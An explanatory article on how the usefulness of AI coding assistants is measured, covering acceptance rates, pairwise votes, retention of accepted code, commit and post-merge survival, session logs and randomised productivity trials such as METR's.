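# Measuring AI coding assistance by what happens after a suggestion is accepted: code persistence and session records

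## The events between a suggestion and maintained code

AI coding assistants use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write and change code for software developers. Companies that build or buy these assistants want to know how much they help. The earliest evidence is the developer's immediate response to suggested code, such as accepting it, ignoring it, or clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Later evidence includes persistence, which is whether the assistant's code is still in place after ten minutes, when the developer saves the work to the project's history, or a year after that. Records of the working session also provide evidence, such as the time it took and the developer's corrections and interruptions.

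Each of these signals corresponds to a particular event in the code's history. Most of these events are ordinary steps in software development that predate AI assistants. They happen in a fairly fixed order, but the way the code first enters the file varies.

### Completion, chat and agents

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) describes three generations of assistant. The first was inline completion, and its best-known example is GitHub Copilot, which appeared in October 2021. Inline completion continues the code that a developer is typing in the editor (the program used to write code), drawing mainly on the nearby text. The code it offers, which the developer can accept or ignore, is called a suggestion.

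Chat-based coding assistance followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The developer asks for something in ordinary language and gets an answer that may contain a whole function (a named block of code that does one job). The developer then moves the code into the file.

A coding agent takes a request, then reads files, edits them and runs commands itself over many steps until it reaches a stopping point. In *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic gives the example of a request to fix failing tests. Tests are small programs that check whether other code behaves as intended. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for and reads the relevant files, edits the code, then runs the tests again. One request can set off dozens of such actions across a project.

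These three are ways of working more than separate products. Copilot now includes all of them, and a developer can accept inline suggestions in one file while an agent edits another.

### From the editor to the shared project

Suppose a developer at an online shop starts writing a function that calculates the delivery charge for an order, and an inline assistant offers ten lines to complete it. As Microsoft explains in *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code*, the suggestion appears as dimmed text at the cursor. The developer can press Tab to accept it, press Escape to dismiss it, or ignore it and keep typing. The developer can also accept only the next word or line, so an "accepted" suggestion may be only part of what was offered.

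This developer presses Tab and accepts all ten lines. The editor's telemetry, which is usage data sent automatically to its maker, now includes one suggestion shown and one accepted. The acceptance rate is the share of shown suggestions that are accepted, calculated over many suggestions.

Accepting a suggestion only puts text in a file. The developer may not have run the code or even read all of it. Over the next few minutes, our developer deletes one line and rewrites two, leaving the other seven as the assistant wrote them. Editor retention is the share of an accepted suggestion that remains in the file after a stated time. Software has to monitor the file while the developer works to measure this, because the project's history doesn't yet contain any trace of the suggestion.

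Version control software records that history. It stores successive states of a project's files so that several people can work on them and go back to earlier versions. Git is a widely used version control program. Developers save a set of changes by making a commit, which GitHub, a hosting service for Git projects and the seller of Copilot, defines as an individual change to one or more files. Git stores each commit with a unique identifier and a record of who made it and when. A diff compares two saved states and marks the added and removed lines.

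A developer may commit after ten minutes or after a week, and the diff shows only the net result of the edits made in that time. The diff for the delivery function contains seven lines from the assistant and two from the developer, but doesn't mark which are which. Any measure of persistence from this point on depends on attribution, which means establishing whether the assistant or the developer wrote each line. One such measure is commit survival, the share of agent-written lines that are present in the developer's commit.

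The commit usually sits on a branch, a parallel version of the project where a developer can work without disturbing the main one. To add the change to the main version, the developer opens a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can read and discuss. Reviewers may comment, approve the change or request further changes, as GitHub explains in *Pull request reviews*. Automated tests often run at this stage too. In our example, a reviewer notices that the function charges for delivery on emailed gift vouchers. The developer adds a line to prevent this, the reviewer approves, and the developer merges the branch, which combines its changes with the main version.

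GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics* include how many pull requests each user merges in a month and how long merging takes. These figures describe how work moves through a team but do not track individual lines of code.

The function is now part of the code the team maintains. Four months later the shop starts delivering abroad, and a colleague changes two of the seven lines. In the eighth month someone finds a rounding error in a third line and fixes it. The other four stay as they were. Git's "blame" feature shows the last commit that modified each line in a file, with its author and date. With that and the stored commits, a researcher can work out each merged line's post-merge survival, which is how long it stayed in the project before a later commit changed or deleted it. Churn, a related shorter-term measure, is the share of newly added lines that developers change or delete within a fixed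 period, often two weeks.

A simple count of changed or deleted lines does not distinguish the change for foreign deliveries from the repair of the rounding error. Only the repair is a corrective change, one that fixes a defect. The shop's expansion abroad is not evidence that the assistant wrote bad code eight months before the repair, or that the developer was wrong to accept it.

### Why acceptance blurs with agents

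An inline suggestion enters the file only when the developer presses a key, so acceptance is a single, visible act. Acceptance is a little less clear in chat. GitHub counts a click on "apply to file", "insert at cursor" or the Copy button as an acceptance, but not copying with the keyboard, even though the developer may then use the code in the same way. Each click counts as one acceptance, however many blocks of code the answer contained.

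With agents, the edit comes first and the developer looks at it later, if at all. GitHub states in *Lines of Code metrics* that its agent does not follow a "suggest then accept" flow, and provides a sample record. In the sample, agent edits account for 345 instances of code generation, 2,342 added lines and 947 deleted lines, with an acceptance count of zero. An acceptance rate computed from that record would be 0%, although no developer had rejected anything.

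The gap varies by agent. The command-line version of Copilot has reported suggested lines since July 2026, according to GitHub's *Improved accuracy and coverage in Copilot usage metrics reports* (2026). A count of suggested lines still doesn't define what it would mean for a developer to accept them.

Some editors ask developers to accept or reject an edit after it has been made. In Microsoft's VS Code, a developer who works with the Copilot agent can choose Keep or Undo for each pending edit. According to Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes*, a pending edit is already on disk, so the program runs with it even before the developer presses Keep. Pressing Keep removes the "pending" mark but does not commit the edit. The editor also keeps edits automatically when the developer stages them (selects them for the next commit). In an older agent mode, which Microsoft plans to remove in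 February 2027, a setting keeps all edits after a delay unless the developer stops the countdown. Changes that an agent makes through terminal commands or scripts never enter the list of pending edits. An edit may therefore be marked as kept because the developer read it carefully, staged it as a routine step, or let the countdown run out.

Permission requests can also show whether a user accepts or rejects an action. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, has a manual mode in which it asks before editing a file or running a command. According to Anthropic, however, interactive sessions in recent versions start by default in a mode where a separate automatic classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. Users in that mode approve few edits individually.

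FlightRecorder is an editor extension that records Copilot's activity for research. Dick, Bliem and colleagues (2026) report in *FlightRecorder* that it captures accepted inline completions cleanly. It captures an agent's edit as soon as the agent applies it, before the developer can review it. If the developer then discards the edit, a researcher can only infer this from a later snapshot in which the code is missing. For agent work, the commit is therefore often the first firm sign that a developer wanted the code, though an imperfect one, because Claude Code will make the commit itself on request.

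Agents leave a detailed log of each session, which inline completion does not. Claude Code writes every message, action and result to a file on the developer's computer. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects such logs from public projects whose developers chose to install a logging tool. The tool links each stretch of a session to a commit and marks the lines in that commit as human-written or agent-written. Each log contains the session trajectory, the time-ordered record of what the developer and the assistant did. It also contains pushback, meaning user messages that correct or reject what the agent has just done, or report a failure in it. Pushback is available within minutes, well before anyone can know whether the code will last.

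### What "quality of help" can mean

The most obvious meaning is correct code. The delivery function should charge the right amount for vouchers and foreign orders as well as ordinary parcels. Tests and later defect reports provide some evidence of this, though tests cover only the cases somebody thought of.

Time saved is a separate measure, and it is harder to measure than it sounds. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) notes that studies of assistants measure even task completion time in several ways, including direct timing, rating scales, percentage estimates and interviews. The result also depends on whose time is counted. If an assistant saves the author ten minutes of typing but the reviewer needs twenty more minutes to understand the code, the team has saved no time.

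Help can also mean that code needs little maintenance later. ISO 25010, an international standard for software quality, defines maintainability as how effectively and efficiently people can modify a product to improve it, correct it or adapt it to new circumstances. Code can be correct when it is merged and still be hard to maintain. If the assistant had written the domestic delivery price into a dozen places, the function would have worked until the shop began to deliver abroad, and then someone would have had to change each of them.

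A fourth meaning is that the developer should understand the result. The computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey uses the term cognitive debt for the loss of that understanding when a team moves fast. Storey (2026), in *Cognitive debt*, draws on Peter Naur's older idea that a program is a theory in its developers' minds about what the software does and how people can change it. She describes a student team that, seven or eight weeks into a course, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but Storey found that nobody on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts fitted together. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) places technical debt, the shortcuts that make later changes harder, in the code and cognitive debt in people. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commit*,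 likewise count technical expertise and a sense of ownership among the long-term parts of productivity.

A single function can have some of these four qualities and lack others. The delivery code might be correct, quick to produce and easy to change, even though the developer who pressed Tab doesn't know why it applies the discount before checking the free-delivery threshold.

Nobody can observe any of the four directly across thousands of developers, so researchers and companies use proxies, which are quantities they can measure instead. A proxy is only as good as the reasoning that connects it to what it stands for. Borg and colleagues use the time a developer needs to adapt existing code as a proxy for maintainability, arguing that more maintainable code should take less time and effort to change. They regard acceptance rates as far removed from both maintainability and productivity. Baumann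 and colleagues call session duration an imperfect proxy because it omits part of the user's own time.

Persistence is also a proxy. Its use rests on the assumption that developers remove or rewrite code that does not serve them, so code that stays has probably been useful. It therefore relates most naturally to correctness and low maintenance. Its connection to understanding is weak at best, since developers may be afraid to change a line because nobody understands it.

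Proxies also differ in how soon they are available, and this often decides which ones people use. A company that wants to choose between two versions of an assistant this month cannot wait a year for survival data. Even the fast signals reach an administrator with some delay. Copilot's usage data becomes available within two full days after the day closes, according to GitHub's *Copilot metrics*, and older editor versions do not send line counts at all. The rough waiting times below start when the assistant produces the code, except in the last two rows, where they start at the merge.

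| Point in time | Signal available | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion appears | Number and length of suggestions shown | None |
| Developer accepts or ignores it | Acceptance rate, votes | Seconds |
| Code sits in the open file | Editor retention | Minutes |
| Agent session runs | Session trajectory, pushback, interruptions | Minutes to hours |
| Developer commits | Commit survival | Minutes to days |
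| Colleagues review the pull request | Comments, approvals, requests for changes | Hours to weeks |
| Developer merges the branch | Merged or abandoned, time to merge | Hours to weeks |
| First weeks after the merge | Churn | The chosen period, often two weeks |
| Later maintenance | Post-merge survival, corrective changes | Months to years |

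## Acceptance and votes

An acceptance rate treats every shown suggestion as rejected unless the developer accepts it, even if the developer just kept typing. A rejection may therefore mean that the developer read the code and disliked it, or was thinking about something else and never looked at it.

Published acceptance rates vary considerably. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, reported 27% for Copilot, against 10% in trials of an earlier completion system, IntelliCode Compose. They thought the two systems probably differed in the kind of completion they offered, or perhaps in their interface. Among Copilot's users in the United States, the rate averaged 23.5% at weekends and 21.2% during working hours on weekdays. A single figure is hard to interpret without knowing who was coding and what they were working on.

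### Votes between two completions

Pairwise voting avoids some of these problems by showing a developer the output of two models at the same time. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a free extension for the VS Code editor that displays two completions, one above the other, each from a different model. The developer presses Tab to insert the upper one, Shift+Tab to insert the lower one, or keeps typing to reject both. Inserting a completion counts as a vote for the model that wrote it.

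To turn votes into a ranking, Chi and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from head-to-head results. It gives each model *i* a strength β<sub>i</sub>, and the probability that model *i* beats model *j* is

e<sup>β<sub>i</sub></sup> / (e<sup>β<sub>i</sub></sup> + e<sup>β<sub>j</sub></sup>).

Two models of equal strength each win half the time. A lead of 0.4 in strength corresponds to winning about 60% of votes.

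In three months, the extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions from 10 models but collected only 11,604 votes from 1,642 users, or about one vote for every 390 suggestions. Users were less likely to choose either completion, and so to vote, when they had to wait longer for the pair.

Position matters even more, with users picking the upper completion 86% of the time. Chi and colleagues doubted that people were pressing Tab by reflex, because the median time to choose the upper completion was six seconds (nine for the lower one). They also randomised the order so that no model gained from appearing on top more often, but this does not make each vote more informative. If 72% of votes went to the upper completion whatever it contained, and the other 28% split evenly between the two positions, the upper completion would still win 86% of the time, and only that 28% of votes would reflect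 the code.

The resulting ranking correlated at 0.62 with the coding section of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbot answers, and at 0.1 or less with most of the fixed test sets used to score coding models. Votes evidently reflect something that those tests don't measure, which could be usefulness in real work or a taste that voters on both sites share. A vote also records only which of two completions was better, so the winner may still be poor code. Chi and colleagues list code persistence and the trajectory of a user's work among the measures a later version could add.

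### Acceptance and perceived productivity

Ziegler and colleagues, who all worked at GitHub, had already compared acceptance with persistence in 2022. They emailed a survey to 17,420 people using a free preview of Copilot for their everyday programming, and matched 2,047 responses to four weeks of usage data.

The survey contained 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", which users rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Other statements covered frustration, staying focused, learning from suggestions and the quality of the resulting code. Answers to all 12 were correlated, so the researchers averaged them into one productivity score per person.

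Copilot's telemetry checked each accepted suggestion after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds. It counted a suggestion as "unchanged" if the text was still identical, and as "mostly unchanged" if the edit distance was below 33%. Edit distance is the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, expressed here as a percentage. The looser category exists because a long suggestion that needs a few corrections may still have saved work.

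Ziegler and colleagues expected persistence to be the better guide, since a developer who accepts wrong code loses time both reading it and removing it. The acceptance rate turned out to have the highest correlation with the productivity score, at 0.24. The correlations for persistence depend heavily on the denominator:

| Measure | 30 seconds | 120 seconds | 300 seconds | 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
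| Mostly unchanged, per suggestion shown | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Unchanged, per suggestion shown | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Mostly unchanged, per suggestion accepted | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Unchanged, per suggestion accepted | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The measures in the upper two rows correlate with the score almost as strongly as acceptance does because they include acceptance. The share of shown suggestions that survive is the acceptance rate multiplied by the share of accepted suggestions that survive. The lower two rows measure only the second factor, which is almost unrelated to the score. This isn't because developers varied too little, at least for the strictest measure. The share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after ten minutes had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points across users, and its correlation with the score was zero.

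The researchers were surprised, and proposed that a suggestion a developer uses as a template and then reworks may help more than a perfect but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes. This explanation is plausible, and it is a real objection to treating every later edit as a sign of failure.

Even the strongest correlation in the study, 0.24, is weak, though. Differences in acceptance account for about 6% of the variation in the productivity score. The direction of influence is also unclear. Someone who is enthusiastic about Copilot may accept more of its suggestions and rate it higher in a survey without getting more done than a sceptical colleague.

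### Perceived and measured speed

The productivity score records the developers' own opinion, as Ziegler and colleagues noted. They cited an earlier study of 25 people in which developers liked Copilot but did not finish their tasks measurably faster.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, later collected both opinions and completion times from the same people in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large projects of about 1.1 million lines of code each. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task either to be done without generative AI or to let developers use any AI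 tool if they wished. Most of those who used AI worked in Cursor, an editor with a built-in chat and agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

The measured effect is the percentage change in average completion time when AI was allowed, compared with when it was disallowed. Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would shorten their tasks by 24%. After the study, they believed it had shortened them by 20%. The researchers estimated that it had lengthened them by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

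The developers also reported the completion times themselves, but these reports avoid a weakness of estimates of time saved, which require a developer to imagine doing the same task without AI. To report a completion time, a developer only has to remember how long the task took. Random assignment replaces the imagined comparison with one between two sets of tasks.

The trial doesn't prove that acceptance is unrelated to real productivity, since Becker and colleagues did not set out to relate acceptance rates to speed, and 16 people would be too few to do so. Their result is also an average. If all developers overestimated the benefit by the same amount, the assistant could still have helped those with high acceptance rates most. But GitHub's finding is evidence about output only if developers can tell how much an assistant helps them, and in this trial they could not tell whether it was helping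 at all.

In a note on how it communicates its research, METR (2025) judged the poor estimates to be a much more robust result than the slowdown. The slowdown does not hold everywhere. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, ran a randomised trial in which 96 Google engineers each did the same complex task, and estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%, again with a wide interval.

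METR's later work suggests the slowdown may no longer hold. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the 10 developers who returned from the first trial, AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18%, with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. For the 47 new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer.

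Both intervals include zero, and the researchers also consider the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trial therefore tended to miss the people and tasks for which AI saves the most time, so the true saving is probably larger. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have added to this bias. Timing tasks had also become difficult, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

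Opinions have meanwhile become more favourable. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. For the value of their work, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. METR's own staff gave lower figures than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. That trial, of 16 developers, is the only study METR knows of that has compared self-reports with experimental results for the same people on the same measure. Nobody has established how large the gap between perception and measurement is with current tools.

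In a newer design, nobody has to work without AI. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two Claude models, and everyone spent eight hours making the same program run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design compares assistants by performance, which is often what a company choosing one wants to know, but it doesn't measure the benefit over having no assistant.

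### Changing which suggestions count

A company can also raise its acceptance rate without improving the code it suggests, by showing fewer of the suggestions that developers would reject. Some filtering of this kind always happens. In GitHub's 2022 data, the average user reached about 13,000 points at which Copilot could have made a suggestion, saw 1,872 suggestions and accepted 504. That is 27% of the suggestions shown, but 4% of the opportunities.

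Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, worked out when hiding a suggestion makes sense. Showing one costs the time that the developer spends checking it, plus any wait for it to appear. The benefit comes only if the developer accepts, and equals the time to write the code by hand minus the time to edit the accepted version. Showing the suggestion therefore saves time on average only if the probability of acceptance is above

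(checking time + waiting time) / (writing time − editing time).

If checking a suggestion takes 5 seconds, writing the code by hand takes 30, editing takes 10 and there is no wait, the threshold is 5/(30 − 10), or 25%.

The researchers could not estimate these times well. Their best model of checking time explained only 13% of its variance, so they instead predicted the probability of acceptance and hid suggestions that scored low. Their system, conditional suggestion display from human feedback (CDHF), makes the decision in two stages. The first model uses the existing code and the developer's recent behaviour, and can decide before Copilot generates anything. If it is too uncertain, Copilot generates the suggestion and a second model decides using that as well.

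They tested CDHF on stored records from 535 programmers at Microsoft. With one setting it would have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions that the programmers had seen, and the programmers had in fact rejected 94.7% of those. A stricter filter would have hidden 52.9%, of which they had rejected 91.3%. The acceptance rate in the test data was 22.5%, so the effect on every 1,000 suggestions works out as follows:

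| | No filter | 25.3% hidden | 52.9% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 747 | 471 |
| Suggestions accepted | 225 | 212 | 179 |
| Acceptance rate | 22.5% | 28.3% | 38.0% |

The filters raise the acceptance rate but reduce the number of accepted suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues give larger increases: 7.2 percentage points for the first filter, which would mean a rate of 29.7%, and 45.6% for the second. Their formula subtracts too few suggestions because it treats the share wrongly hidden as a share of accepted suggestions, when it is a share of all suggestions shown. They expected the 45.6% to be an overestimate.

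Hiding suggestions may still be a good idea, because developers lose fewer useful completions than useless ones and an editor that interrupts less may be more pleasant to use. But the acceptance rate would rise by the same amount whether the filter helped developers, made no difference or annoyed them by withholding code they wanted. Mozannar and colleagues say that only a user study could determine whether the filter makes developers more productive.

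The numerator, the number of accepted suggestions, is just as easy to change. Ziegler and colleagues note that cutting each suggestion in half and offering the halves in turn would probably turn one acceptance into two. Mozannar and colleagues tested a version of this. They took 164 programming problems with known solutions, cut each solution off at every point, and used a model trained on real acceptances to predict which fragment a developer would be most likely to accept. When the prompt already contained at least one line of the solution, that fragment ended within the first fifth of the remaining code for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, it was only the first token, a piece of code about as long as a word. The training data came only from Copilot, whose suggestions may have been short, so the effect could differ in size elsewhere.

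### Predicting acceptance without the code

In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) predicted with high accuracy whether developers would accept a suggestion, without looking at the suggested code. They used six months of records from a large technology company, covering about 66,000 suggestions to 113 developers on 12 projects. Their result suggests that acceptance is not mainly a judgement of the code.

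Their predictor, a small neural network called CSAP, uses 12 inputs. Seven describe the developer's past week, including how many suggestions they accepted and the time between suggestions. Four describe the project in a similar way, and the last is the editor version. None describes the suggestion itself. The researchers considered using its length and its similarity to the preceding code, but dropped both because they differed too little between accepted and rejected suggestions.

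CSAP correctly predicted whether developers would accept a suggestion 97.3% of the time. But developers at this company accepted only about 10% of suggestions, so a program that always predicted rejection would be right about 90% of the time. On a more demanding test with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, CSAP was right 92.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The suggested code may still affect whether developers accept it. CSAP's most important input was the editor version, and removing it lowered accuracy in the balanced test by 9.6 percentage points. The company would not disclose which model had written each suggestion, but it confirmed that newer editor versions went with newer models, so CSAP had indirect information about which model wrote the code. The second most important input, a developer's past acceptance rate, may also partly reflect the quality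 of the suggestions, because someone who works in a language that the model handles well consistently gets better suggestions and accepts more of them.

Mozannar and colleagues also got a different result at Microsoft. With information about the suggestion, their model scored a randomly chosen accepted suggestion higher than a randomly chosen rejected one about 78% to 80% of the time. Without that information, the figure was only 63%, where chance is 50%. They described each suggestion in much more detail than Jiang and colleagues did, using a numerical summary of its content and Copilot's confidence in it. Length and similarity may be too crude to capture what developers respond to.

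The two studies do agree that acceptance depends heavily on the person and the moment. In earlier work, Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers review their sessions and label what they were doing at each suggestion, such as thinking or checking documentation. Adding those labels raised the accuracy of acceptance predictions from 62% to 84%. A difference in acceptance rate between two teams may therefore come from their habits, projects or how busy they were, so it does not show which team's assistant writes better code.

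### The case for acceptance

Most of these problems shrink when a company compares two versions of an assistant in a controlled experiment. Assigning developers at random spreads cautious and enthusiastic users over both versions. Keeping the rules for showing suggestions and their typical length the same prevents either version from gaining by changing what gets counted. Ziegler and colleagues recommend a similar use. They consider acceptance helpful for judging small changes to the underlying model, but advise against using it as the only criterion of quality or when the way the assistant operates has changed substantially.

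Acceptance data is very easy to collect for that purpose. Users in GitHub's study saw about 22 suggestions per hour of activity, so a thousand of them would produce about 22,000 accept-or-reject decisions in an hour, without filling in a form or changing how they work. A fault that makes suggestions useless would lower the acceptance rate the same day. By comparison, METR's first trial needed roughly 490 hours of developers' time, at $150 an hour, to obtain 246 completion times.

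Acceptance is still related to usefulness, despite the statistical objections. A rejected suggestion can give a developer an idea, but an inline assistant can save typing only when the developer accepts a suggestion. Developers who reject nearly everything get little code from it, however good the suggestions are. Persistence measures also depend on acceptance, since only accepted code can stay in the file.

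## Retention of accepted code in the editor

After a developer accepts a suggestion, they may keep it whole, edit it to any degree, or delete it. Researchers measure how much of it remains in several ways, which can give very different results for the same edit.

### Three measures of one edit

Suppose the assistant at the online shop writes a 10-line function of 300 characters, in which a variable (a named value) called `tax` appears once on each of six lines. The developer accepts the function and renames the variable to `vat`, which doesn't change how the function works.

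Under the strictest measure, each accepted suggestion scores 1 if its text is identical after the chosen time and 0 otherwise, so the renamed function scores 0. The retention rate is the average of these scores.

Another measure is the share of unchanged lines, here 40% (four of ten). Researchers can also count tokens instead of lines, which makes the rename look much smaller because it changes only six tokens.

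The third measure uses edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which counts the fewest characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace. Changing `tax` to `vat` takes two replacements, so six occurrences take 12. If s<sub>0</sub> is the accepted text and s<sub>t</sub> is the text after time t, retention is

1 − (Levenshtein distance between s<sub>0</sub> and s<sub>t</sub>) / (length of the longer text).

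For the renamed function this is 1 − 12/300, or 96%.

Two other edits to the same function show what each measure picks up:

| Edit | Whole suggestion intact | Lines unchanged | One minus normalised edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable on six lines | 0% | 40% | 96% |
| Fix a bug by changing `>` to `>=` | 0% | 90% | 99.7% |
| Insert 10 new lines (300 characters) in the middle | 0% | 100% | 50% |

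The bug fix is the only edit that corrects a fault in the assistant's code, yet it scores highest on the edit-distance measure. The inserted lines halve the score even though all of the assistant's characters remain.

The waiting time and the denominator also matter, and companies don't always state them. *Full Line Code Completion* (2024), which describes a system from the editor maker JetBrains, defines persistence rate only as the share of code that stays in the file "for some time". According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, a new Copilot model increased "accepted-and-retained characters" by 20%. GitHub added this measure because optimising for acceptance could favour short, simple suggestions, but doesn't give its formula or time window. The acceptance rate also rose by 12%, so part of the gain may come from developers accepting more suggestions. Longer suggestions would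 also raise the count, even if developers kept the same share of each one.

### Edits to accepted code in DECODE

*How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) tracks how developers changed completions after accepting them. Its dataset, DECODE (Developer Edits of Code Dataset), comes from a VS Code extension that offers completions from many models and saves a snapshot of the current file whenever the developer pauses for one second. The researchers dropped any snapshot taken within 10 seconds of the previous one.

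The study started with 4,110 developers who had accepted completions. It compared the opening lines of each developer's files to find later versions of the right file. It then ran Git's diff on successive snapshots to trace which lines belonged to the completion, which narrowed 6.5 million lines of code to about 772,000. Finally, it filtered out snapshots that no longer resembled the original completion.

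The final dataset contains 53,614 before-and-after pairs from 1,141 developers, and three-quarters of the pairs are in Python. The pairs come from the edit histories of 5,831 completions. A typical history has four snapshots and lasts about 50 minutes, though the longest covers more than nine months. When the researchers checked 125 pairs by hand, they found their software had detected 94.7% of the edits.

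Liang and colleagues do not name the extension, but it is probably the one that Chi and colleagues built to collect votes. Three people worked on both projects, and all 10 models in the voting study are among the 20 in DECODE. If it is the same extension, developers chose most of these completions from a pair, and may have kept more of them than if they had seen only one suggestion at a time.

DECODE's retention measure is a variant of the edit-distance formula:

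code remaining = 1 − (characters removed + characters replaced) / (characters in the original completion).

Characters that the developer adds don't lower the retention score, so an accepted function with 10 inserted lines but otherwise unchanged would score 100%. A separate measure gives the share of the final code that the developer added.

Developers abandoned 31% of completions within the first 15 minutes, which is also when they made most of their edits. The first edit removed the completion 21% of the time. When the first edit customised the completion instead, the next edit removed it 23% of the time. By the end of the recorded history, developers had usually kept either almost all of a completion or almost none of it.

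Liang and colleagues conclude that developers put little effort into adapting the code. Part of their evidence is that the developer's additions made up less than 5% of the final code in 36% of cases, but the additions were larger in the other 64%. The median completion was 97 characters long, but the median edit distance between the first and last versions was 329. Deleting 97 characters takes only 97 edits, so many developers probably wrote a good deal of new code in and around the completion.

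The researchers also used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to sort the edits in each snapshot into types. Its classifications matched those of human raters on 94% of a sample of 120 pairs.

| Type of edit | Share of snapshots | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changing functionality | 56% | Adding a method or changing the logic |
| Improving code quality | 14% | Fixing syntax or adding a comment |
| Customising | 10% | Renaming a variable or changing a fixed value |
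| Removing | 9% | Deleting the completion or commenting it out |

The model could also label code as unchanged, which may account for the missing 11%. The 9% for removal is compatible with developers abandoning 31% of completions, because the table counts a completion many times if it lasts for many snapshots, usually under other types of edit.

Developers who removed accepted code did so an average of 23.6 minutes after acceptance. Quality improvements came at 28.3 minutes on average, customisation at 49.3 minutes, and changes in functionality later still. A change in functionality may be a repair or an extension, and the timing suggests that extension is common. Low retention after an hour may therefore mean that the developer has moved on to the next feature.

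The share of code remaining differed between models by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.04), but these differences accounted for only about 0.2% of the variation, so retention is a weak basis for ranking models. The newest model in the dataset, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dates from February 2025, so the absolute figures may not apply to current assistants.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict the final version of a completion from the original and the developer's first edit. On 15 problems written for the test, the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 0.71 out of 1. In 71% of their errors, the large models reverted the developer's edit to the original code. Smaller models improved after further training on DECODE, but the best of them reached only 0.53.

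### What the similarity filter removes

DECODE's filter uses CodeBERTScore, which compares two pieces of code using a neural network's numerical representations of them. The researchers kept a snapshot if it scored at least 0.68 against the original completion. They also kept snapshots that scored zero so that complete deletions would stay in the data.

About 68% of the extracted snippets met the threshold. The rest included complete deletions, which the exception preserved, and heavily rewritten versions, which the filter discarded. DECODE therefore underrepresents completions that developers kept in part, and the filter is part of the reason developers appear to keep either almost all of a completion or almost none of it.

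The filter can also cut a history short. If a developer gradually rewrites a completion over an hour, the later snapshots fall below 0.68 and the filter removes them. The history then ends at the last version that still resembled the original, and its retention score is too high. Liang and colleagues noticed that the filter reduced the number of edits but left the number of histories about the same, which fits this explanation. Cleaning as a whole reduced the number of developers from about 4,000 to about 1,000, but Liang and colleagues don't report how much of the reduction came from the filter.

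Once an accepted completion has changed beyond recognition, software can easily misidentify unrelated nearby lines as a new version of it.

An earlier study, *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues, 2024), found a similar split among 40,938 accepted suggestions without using such a filter. The suggestions were in Ansible, a language for automating the management of computer systems. Users left 60.6% of them unedited and deleted 18.2%. They changed less than half of the text in 13.9% of cases and at least half in 6.6%. In the remaining 0.7%, they made minor edits that included replacing the module name, which determines what action the code performs. Users therefore left unedited or deleted nearly four-fifths of the suggestions, so the filter is unlikely to fully explain the pattern in DECODE. However, Ansible suggestions are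 short and follow a fixed structure, which may make them easier to keep or discard whole.

Sahoo and colleagues turned these categories into a "strong acceptance rate". A suggestion counts only if the user accepts it, doesn't delete it, edits less than half of it and leaves the module name unchanged. This lowered the acceptance rate from 65.9% to 49.1%. The module name rule makes sense for most edits, since the wrong module usually makes the rest of the suggestion wrong too. But in 20% of the cases where users edited the name, they only shortened it, for example from `ansible.builtin.debug` to `debug`. Those suggestions count as failures even though the module was correct.

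### Retention in writing and programming

*Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (Davalos and Zhang, September 2026) found much lower retention of accepted code. It compared what programmers and writers did with AI output. Programmers kept only 13.7% of accepted code suggestions intact and discarded 62.2%. They never kept code copied from a chat assistant intact, and discarded 81.1% of it. In stories and essays, 92.8% of the characters that AI contributed were still in the final document, and writers deleted AI text slightly less often than their own.

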